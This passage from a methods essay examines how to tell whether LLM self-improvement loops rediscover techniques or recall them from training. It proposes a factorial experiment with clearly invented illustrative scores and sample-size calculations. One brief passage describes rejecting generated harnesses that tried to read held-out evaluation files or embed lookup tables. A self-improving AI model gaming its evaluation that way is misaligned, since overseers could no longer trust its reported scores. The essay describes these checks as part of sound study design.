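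Beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing are decades old, but applying them to language model calls was new. The prompt asked GPT-4 to improve a search program and to be creative, so standard search algorithms were an obvious choice. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can combine known parts in a way it had probably not seen, which is more than recall but less than inventing a search method.

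GPT-4 also suggested treating the choice between solutions as a bandit problem and using upper confidence bounds, an idea that AIDE₈₅ uses in its search policy. GPT-4 is an older model and produced the idea without seeing anything from the AIDE² run, which strengthens the case that AIDE²'s proposer recalled it.

Cutoff tests can also mislead because later stages of training can include text newer than the stated cutoff, and a technique may have circulated in code or preprints before its formal publication. Researchers should list the techniques before the run and report which ones the agent missed, so that they can't search the literature for matches afterwards.

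A more recent test shows how hard it is to rule out earlier exposure. Du and Chung (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026) studied Station, a simulated research community in which six AI agents run experiments and read each other's papers. They gave the agents questions from three published papers, withheld the papers, disabled internet access, and counted how many of the original findings appeared in the agents' reports. Two comparison systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, received the same questions and at least as much time for experiments.

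| Topic of the original paper | Conference | Findings recovered by Station | Best comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning inside a game-playing agent | ICLR 2025 | 75.8% | 19.2% |
| Low-rank structure in language model outputs | ICLR 2026 | 70.4% | 37.0% |
| How recurrent networks represent time | ICLR 2026 | 41.9% | 11.1% |

These tasks do not exclude prior knowledge. The models' cutoffs ranged from January 2025 to January 2026, and the planning paper came out in April 2025. ICLR submissions normally become public months before the conference, so the other two papers may also have appeared before the latest cutoff. Du and Chung acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models had seen the papers.

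The paper makes two arguments against prior knowledge as the main explanation. First, the comparison systems and direct prompting failed to recover most of the findings, though the paper gives no figures for direct prompting. Second, a finding counted only if the report supported it with experimental evidence. Both arguments are reasonable, but a system can fail to use knowledge it has, and an agent that partly remembers a result knows which experiment to run.

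Station may also be better at getting models to recall what they already know. At regular intervals, its agents had to review their work in response to a randomly chosen prompt, and two of the 11 prompts asked them to recall how a human researcher had solved a similar problem. Removing both these reviews and a supervising agent that discouraged changes of direction lowered recovery on the planning task from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still far above the comparison systems, so the prompts can't explain most of Station's lead. A fairer test of recall would give the same models the same prompts without letting them run experiments.

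Station's two exploratory tasks provide cleaner evidence. In one, agents studied how a model can pick up a trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on another model's number sequences. They found that the effect rose and then fell as the model's trainable add-on grew larger. A paper published in June 2026, after all the models' training cutoffs, reported the same pattern. In the other, the agents found a method for reducing errors in image descriptions, and it closely matched one in another paper from that month.

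The agents could not have recalled either paper. But Du and Chung looked through the results for interesting findings and reported those that were new or matched concurrent work, so the number of unmatched findings is unknown. Later work showed that the rise and fall disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned for each size, so agents and human researchers can independently reach the same result because their experiments share a flaw.

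### Removing a technique from the model's knowledge

Unlearning methods retrain a model so that it can no longer produce specific information. Under a proposal called "unlearning as ablation", researchers would remove a known result and the material that reveals it, then test whether the model can derive the result again. To apply this to a harness, they would remove a technique such as bandit search from an open model, confirm that the model no longer describes or implements it, and use that model as the proposer.

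If the technique reappears in response to evidence from the run, and the removal was complete, the loop has rediscovered it. If it doesn't reappear, the loop may have depended on recall, or the retraining may have damaged skills the proposer needs. Removing an unrelated technique from another copy of the model by the same method would help distinguish these explanations. If both copies get worse at writing edits, the retraining has caused general damage.

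Incomplete removal is the most serious problem. Researchers have often recovered supposedly deleted information by rewording a question or briefly retraining the model on related text. A proposer reads thousands of lines of logs and code, any of which could also bring the information back. A model's failure to name a technique is therefore weak evidence that it has lost the technique. A stronger check would be to request code that does the same job, vary the wording of the request, and retrain a copy of the model on related text to see whether the technique returns unusually fast.

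Unlearning can also remove too much. Someone who has never heard of bandit algorithms can still understand that neglected options deserve another try. If unlearning removes that general idea too, the agent's failure to rediscover the algorithm is weak evidence about the self-improvement loop.

Training a new model on data that excludes the technique would avoid hidden remnants of it, provided the filter also catches paraphrases and code that implements it. This would be expensive, but the proposer-swap results make it more realistic. If models with 9 or 20 billion parameters can write useful edits, researchers don't need to train a frontier model for the experiment.

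### Tasks with a new or altered mechanism

Researchers can change the task rather than the proposer's knowledge, either by making success depend on a rule that no training document contains or by altering a familiar system so that the usual solution fails. A proposer that finds the new rule must have used evidence from the run. One that keeps applying the familiar solution is relying on prior knowledge despite contrary evidence.

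Tasks built around a new rule fail as controls if the rule is an old one under another name or if the task description reveals it. They can also be so artificial that success on them is weak evidence of how well an agent would do at ordinary harness engineering.

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) presents a benchmark that addresses several of these problems. A generator uses private random seeds to create simulated systems, such as populations competing for hidden resources. An agent has a limited budget for experiments and writes a program to explain what it observes. A separate fitting procedure estimates the numbers in that program, so the agent only has to find the structure. The final program must predict the results of experiments the agent never saw, including unfamiliar interventions and much longer runs.

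For 12 of the 20 subject areas and the transfer problems described below, the generator rejects any system whose equations match one of 300 named laws. This check rarely matters, because only about one in 20,000 candidates from two of the generators matched a named law. Agents are very unlikely to recall a complete solution, but they could still recall and use familiar parts, such as saturation curves and exponentials, and the descriptions identify the general setting.

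Nine language models each solved between 21% and 60% of the 80 systems, with GPT 6 Astra solving the most at 48. Current models can therefore sometimes find a structure they have not seen before. In 55% of the failures, the agent had bought enough data to fit the true structure but did not find it.

The benchmark also tests whether a good start helps. Ji and colleagues created pairs of systems that share a mechanism and, for each pair, a control system that matches the second system except that it lacks the mechanism. Some agents began the later investigation with a correct program for the first system that they had either discovered themselves or received from the researchers.

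| Second system | Agents with a correct first program | Agents without one |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the mechanism | 15 of 42 solved (36%) | 5 of 64 solved (8%) |
| Lacks the mechanism | 2 of 42 solved (5%) | 1 of 64 solved (2%) |

A correct program helped much more when its mechanism was relevant, so the advantage did not come just from having a well-written example. Similarly, a starting harness may help a great deal if it contains a useful component that the proposer can't recall. However, there were only four sets of related systems, and agents that discovered a correct program may have been stronger to begin with.

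Ji and colleagues' results suggest that component-removal experiments should score what an agent's code does rather than whether it matches the removed component. Of the 230 programs that passed their hidden tests, 224 differed from the true program in their terms, so a search for matching code would have missed nearly all of them.

Yang, Yang and colleagues tested an actual harness loop in an altered environment. They planted a fault that made the failing test stop with an error, and only one specific action, named in the error message, could fix it. General advice about careful testing did not help. The loop failed to record the fix in the harness. Held-out scores fell from 78.3% to 76.1% in one condition and from 76.1% to 71.7% in another that gave the proposer the error text more directly.

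They conclude that their loop is effective at recall and that they have no evidence of discovery. The result supports that description of this loop, since it kept writing its usual advice. But the agents already solved more than three-quarters of the tasks before editing. If the fault affected all of those tasks, most agents must have read the error and applied the remedy within the attempt, so they had little reason to store it. A harder test would hide the remedy so that an agent could find it only by comparing several attempts.

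### What each control can establish

| Control | What a clear result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | That the proposer needs the run in order to write the technique, if it appears often | If it is rare, whether logs remind the proposer of something it knows |
| Shuffled feedback | That the content of the feedback makes no difference, if real feedback works better than both shuffled feedback and none | Whether that content prompts a memory or supports a new idea |
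| Component removal | That the starting harness must contain the component, if it returns reliably | Where the returning component came from |
| Different proposers | That the gain requires knowledge only the stronger model has, if a weaker one does as well | Knowledge the models share, and hints built into the loop |
| Techniques newer than the cutoff | Recall of the later publication, if the cutoff is reliable | Recall of older ingredients or earlier versions |
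| Unlearning | Recall of the technique, if removal was complete | Hidden remnants and, after a failure, damage to other skills |
| New or altered mechanisms | Recall of the complete solution, if the proposer finds the mechanism | Recall of its parts, and whether the result extends to ordinary tasks |

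## A full experiment worked through

One experiment can measure both how much the starting harness matters and how much the proposer relies on prior knowledge. The same loop runs several times from each of several starting harnesses, and for each harness the proposer gets true feedback in some runs and shuffled feedback in others. The design below is a proposal, and its scores are invented. Part of the method comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers had to separate the effects of a population's past from those of luck.

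### Replicate populations from different founders

*Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (Travisano, Mongold and colleagues, 1995) used twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria. All twelve descended from a single ancestor, but each had adapted separately to the sugar glucose for 2,000 generations. The researchers took one clone from each population and used it to found three new populations, 36 in total. These then evolved for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

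Adaptation, chance and history affect the results of such an experiment in different ways. Adaptation changes the average of all 36 populations. Chance makes the three populations from the same clone differ from one another. History makes populations from different clones differ by more than chance alone would produce.

The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, but their descendants ended with similar fitness. The descendants' cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended more on their ancestry. Similarly, a self-improvement loop selects for score, so harnesses that start out different may converge on score while still differing in code length or cost per task.

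Later experiments suggest that convergence has limits. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* and concluded that selection is less able to make populations converge when they have spent longer apart or adapted to less similar environments. They also describe a lineage that started out less fit than its rival but eventually prevailed because it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. A harness with a low starting score could likewise be easier to improve than one with a higher score.

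### Variation between starts and variation between runs

The same nested comparison works for harnesses, with starting harnesses in place of clones and runs in place of populations. Suppose each start has n runs. Let V_runs be the average variance between runs from the same start, and V_means the variance of the starts' average endpoints. Luck alone would make those averages differ by about V_runs / n, so the variance due to the start is

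V_start = V_means − V_runs / n

The 5G controller experiment described earlier has enough runs to separate the effect of the starting program from luck. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) ran ten searches from each of five starting programs. The five average scores on new signal patterns have a standard deviation of 0.11, whereas luck alone would have produced about 0.04. After subtracting the part due to luck, the standard deviation due to the starting program is still about 0.11, and the standard deviation between runs from the same program is about 0.12. The starting program and luck therefore affected a single run's score about equally.

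The average doesn't show how much the random variation between runs differed by starting program. The standard deviation between runs was about 30 times larger for the fixed-threshold program, the weakest start, than for the best program of an earlier search, so most of the random variation came from the weakest start. The result also describes only these five programs, which the researchers chose deliberately. Estimating how much starting points matter in general would take a larger and more representative set.

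### Where the comparison with bacteria breaks down

Mutations occur without regard to what would help the bacterium. If populations from different founders reach the same fitness, the improvements must have come from selection among random changes. Runs from different starting harnesses may instead end up alike because the model recalls the same improvements from its training.

The nested comparison can't detect knowledge that the proposer brings to every run, because that knowledge raises all the endpoints together. The increase looks like adaptation and adds nothing to the variance between starts or between runs. Measuring the knowledge directly is also hard. Sakarvadia and colleagues leave that to future work and suggest extending their parallel sampling to do it.

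A proposer also differs from mutation because it reads the results of earlier changes before making new ones. Researchers can exploit this by controlling what it reads.

### Three starts and two kinds of feedback

In the proposed experiment, an agent fixes software bugs, and the loop starts from one of three harnesses:

- The expert harness has a search policy, a memory and a verifier.
- The reduced harness is the expert harness with every trace of the verifier removed.
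- The minimal harness has only a shell tool.

Half the runs from each start use true feedback and half use shuffled feedback, which makes six arms. Every run uses the same model, proposer, search tasks, spending limit and maximum of 100 proposals. In all six arms, the loop uses true scores to decide which edits to keep.

The shuffled logs and scores come from a pool that the researchers record beforehand by running other harnesses on the same tasks. They remove any sign of a verifier from the logs. All three starts use the same pool, so a difference between their shuffled arms can't come from what the proposer read.

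In runs from the reduced harness, the researchers record whether a verifier returns as well as whether the score recovers.

Existing experiments come close to this design. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari varied both the starting program and the feedback, but they removed feedback only in the runs that had no starting program. Those runs also never revised an earlier program, so feedback and revision changed together. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) varies them independently, by crossing parent inheritance (whether new candidates build on earlier ones) with the amount of feedback the model receives. It uses ten runs per combination, a capped evaluation budget and a separate held-out set. Replacing parent inheritance with the choice of starting harness would give most of the design proposed here.

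### What each view predicts

Let E(s, f) be the average endpoint of runs from start s with feedback f, in points of held-out score. The experiment estimates three quantities:

- The main effect of the start is E(expert, f) − E(minimal, f), averaged over the two kinds of feedback.
- The main effect of feedback is E(s, true) − E(s, shuffled), averaged over the three starts.
- The interaction is [E(minimal, true) − E(minimal, shuffled)] − [E(expert, true) − E(expert, shuffled)]. It measures how much more the minimal start gains from true feedback than the expert start does.

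The endpoints below are invented to illustrate what each of the three views would predict. Before any editing, the minimal harness scores 50, the reduced one 64 and the expert one 70.

| View | Feedback | Minimal start | Reduced start | Expert start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start largely fixes the end | True | 58 | 68 | 74 |
| | Shuffled | 55 | 67 | 72 |
| Search makes up for a weak start | True | 75 | 76 | 76 |
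| | Shuffled | 58 | 66 | 73 |
| Search draws out what the model knows | True | 75 | 76 | 76 |
| | Shuffled | 74 | 75 | 75 |

With true feedback, the second and third views predict the same endpoints, so an experiment without the shuffled arms could show that weak starts catch up but not whether they need the feedback to do so. The next table gives the effects under each view and invented counts of how many of 16 runs from the reduced harness add a verifier back.

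| View | Start effect, true feedback | Start effect, shuffled feedback | Main effect of feedback | Interaction | Verifier returns, true / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start largely fixes the end | 16 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Search makes up for a weak start | 1 | 15 | 10 | 14 | 15 / 3 |
| Search draws out what the model knows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 / 14 |

Under the second view, the main effect of the starting scaffold is 8 points, the average of a 1-point effect with true feedback and a 15-point effect without it. That average describes neither condition, so researchers should report the effect separately for each kind of feedback.

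Real results will probably fall between these patterns, and the share of the minimal start's gain that depends on correct feedback shows where. Under the second view, the minimal start gains 25 points with true feedback and 8 with shuffled feedback, so 17 of the 25 points (68%) depend on correct feedback. Under the third view, 1 of the 25 points (4%) does. Shuffled logs can mislead the proposer, which would make this share too high, so a few runs with no feedback would be a useful check.

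A ceiling effect could also produce a large interaction, so it helps to repeat the calculation on log-odds, which stretch out differences near 100%. On that scale, true feedback adds 0.78 for the minimal start and 0.16 for the expert start, so a clear interaction remains.

The verifier may reappear often in runs that start from the reduced harness but rarely in runs that start from the minimal one. Biologists can investigate such cases by restarting evolution from saved samples of earlier generations. Blount and colleagues describe a long-running experiment in which one of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 31,000 generations. The researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples taken at 16 points in that population's history. The ability evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later, which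 implies that an earlier mutation had made it possible.

The same test is easy to run if the loop saves every version of its harness. Suppose a verifier appeared late in one run from the minimal harness. The researchers could restart the loop ten times from each of several saved versions. If a verifier appears in two of the ten runs from the version saved at proposal 20, but in nine of the ten from the version saved at proposal 40, an edit between the two probably made a verifier more likely. That edit may have added the repair step that a verifier depends on.

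### How many runs each arm needs

The number of runs depends on how much endpoints vary between runs in the same arm. Let d be the true difference between two arms, measured in standard deviations between runs. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. When d is 1, n is about 16. This formula treats the standard deviation as known, and estimating it from the same runs raises the number to 17.

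The last column below assumes that held-out scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. This is near the upper end of the range Lin and colleagues observed, which was 0.7 to 3.1 points depending on the benchmark and the loop.

| Runs per arm | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
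| 32 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With three runs per arm, a common choice in this literature, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences. The small-sample correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 2.3 standard deviations to about 3, or 9 points. If an expert harness kept a 4-point lead, the experiment would usually fail to detect it.

Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting an equally large difference between two arms, because four averages contribute error instead of two. With 16 runs per arm, the smallest detectable interaction is about 1.4 standard deviations, or 4.2 points. This many runs is enough to detect the 14-point interaction in the invented example, but not a subtle one.

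Counts of returning components need large samples too, unless the difference between arms is large. If a verifier returns in 15 of 16 runs with true feedback and 3 of 16 with shuffled feedback, the difference is clear. But if the true rates are 80% and 50%, the researchers need about 39 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

More held-out tasks can't replace more runs. Suppose each arm has three runs, and the researchers test each finished harness on 2,000 tasks. If scores are near 75% and the harnesses' true scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about 2.6 points. Treating the 6,000 results in each arm as independent would give a standard error of only 0.8 points, so a difference of 2.5 points would look like strong evidence when it could easily be luck.

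Candidates within a run aren't independent either, because they share its history. In one group of Lin and colleagues' searches, 93% of the candidates in one run involved re-ranking the retrieved frames, compared with 2% to 11% in the other four. Lin and colleagues therefore resample whole runs, not questions, when they calculate uncertainty across runs.

The formula also assumes that every arm varies equally, which the 5G results contradict. A small pilot would show which arms vary most, and those should get more of the runs. Welch's t-test, which Lin and colleagues use to compare groups of runs, doesn't require equal variances.

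The full experiment has six arms of 16 runs each, for a total of 96 runs and up to 9,600 proposals. It would cost about $2.1 million if each run cost $22,000, the amount Zhang and colleagues spent on one full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The bug-fixing experiments by Yang, Yang and colleagues cost less than $4,000 for at least 24 runs. At that rate, 96 runs would cost under $16,000.

### A version for a small budget

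A team with less money could keep three of the six arms:

1. expert start, true feedback
2. reduced start, true feedback
3. reduced start, shuffled feedback

Comparing the first two arms shows whether the missing verifier still matters at the end, and comparing the last two shows whether correct feedback helped restore it. With ten runs per arm and 30 proposals per run, the experiment has 900 proposals, less than a tenth of the full number. The 5G experiment used nearly 4,500 proposals, so searches of this size are already practical with an inexpensive model.

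The smaller experiment can't measure the interaction between starting scaffold and feedback. If shuffled feedback lowers the endpoint from the reduced start by 8 points, it might have lowered the endpoint from the expert start by just as much. The drop could then be due entirely to misleading logs, not to the missing verifier.

The experiment also provides little evidence about starts that lack many components, and 30 proposals may be too few to show a slow recovery. Ten runs per arm can detect a difference of about 3.8 points if the standard deviation is 3. That is enough to detect the 6-point starting gap between the reduced and expert harnesses if none of it closes, but not enough to reliably detect the 3 points that remain if half of it closes.

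The number of runs in which the verifier returns may be more informative than the score. If it returned in nine of ten runs with true feedback and two of ten with shuffled feedback, that would be strong evidence that feedback helped (p ≈ 0.006 by Fisher's exact test). Eight against four would be inconclusive (p ≈ 0.17).

### What to fix in advance and what to report

The researchers have many opportunities to change the analysis after seeing the results, so they should fix these things before the first run:

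- The code of all three starting harnesses, and the test of behaviour that decides whether a verifier has returned.
- The exact versions of the model and the proposer, with their stated training cutoffs. Running the arms in random order also protects the comparison if a provider changes a model partway through.
- The proposer's instructions and the pool of shuffled logs. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari sealed their prompt before the first proposal and stored a hash of it, a short code that would reveal any later change.
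- The budget, the number of runs, the rule for selecting the final harness, the main comparisons, and how small a remaining gap counts as having caught up.
- The held-out tasks, and how the researchers separate them from the search tasks. On three of Lin and colleagues' four benchmarks, a held-out question could concern a video that also appeared in the search questions. For bug fixing, all tasks from one repository should go into the same set.

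Lin and colleagues stored the held-out results outside the proposer's workspace so that the proposer could not read them. They also rejected any harness that tried to read files or evaluation logs, or that contained a large lookup table.

Afterwards, the researchers should publish:

- Every proposal, including failures, with the feedback the proposer had read and the loop's decision. In a smaller version of the 5G experiment, 65% of the programs from a Gemini model failed to load or run, compared with 5% from Claude. The same number of proposals can therefore buy very different amounts of search.
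- The endpoint of every run, not just the averages. *Lineage Is Memory* cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which reported how much results varied between sessions on a sealed test set.
- The cost of writing proposals, of scoring them, and of using the finished harness on each task.
- Held-out scores at several levels of spending. *Lineage Is Memory* also cites work by Oved and colleagues in which the ranking of search strategies could reverse as the budget changed, so a start that leads after 30 proposals may trail after 100.
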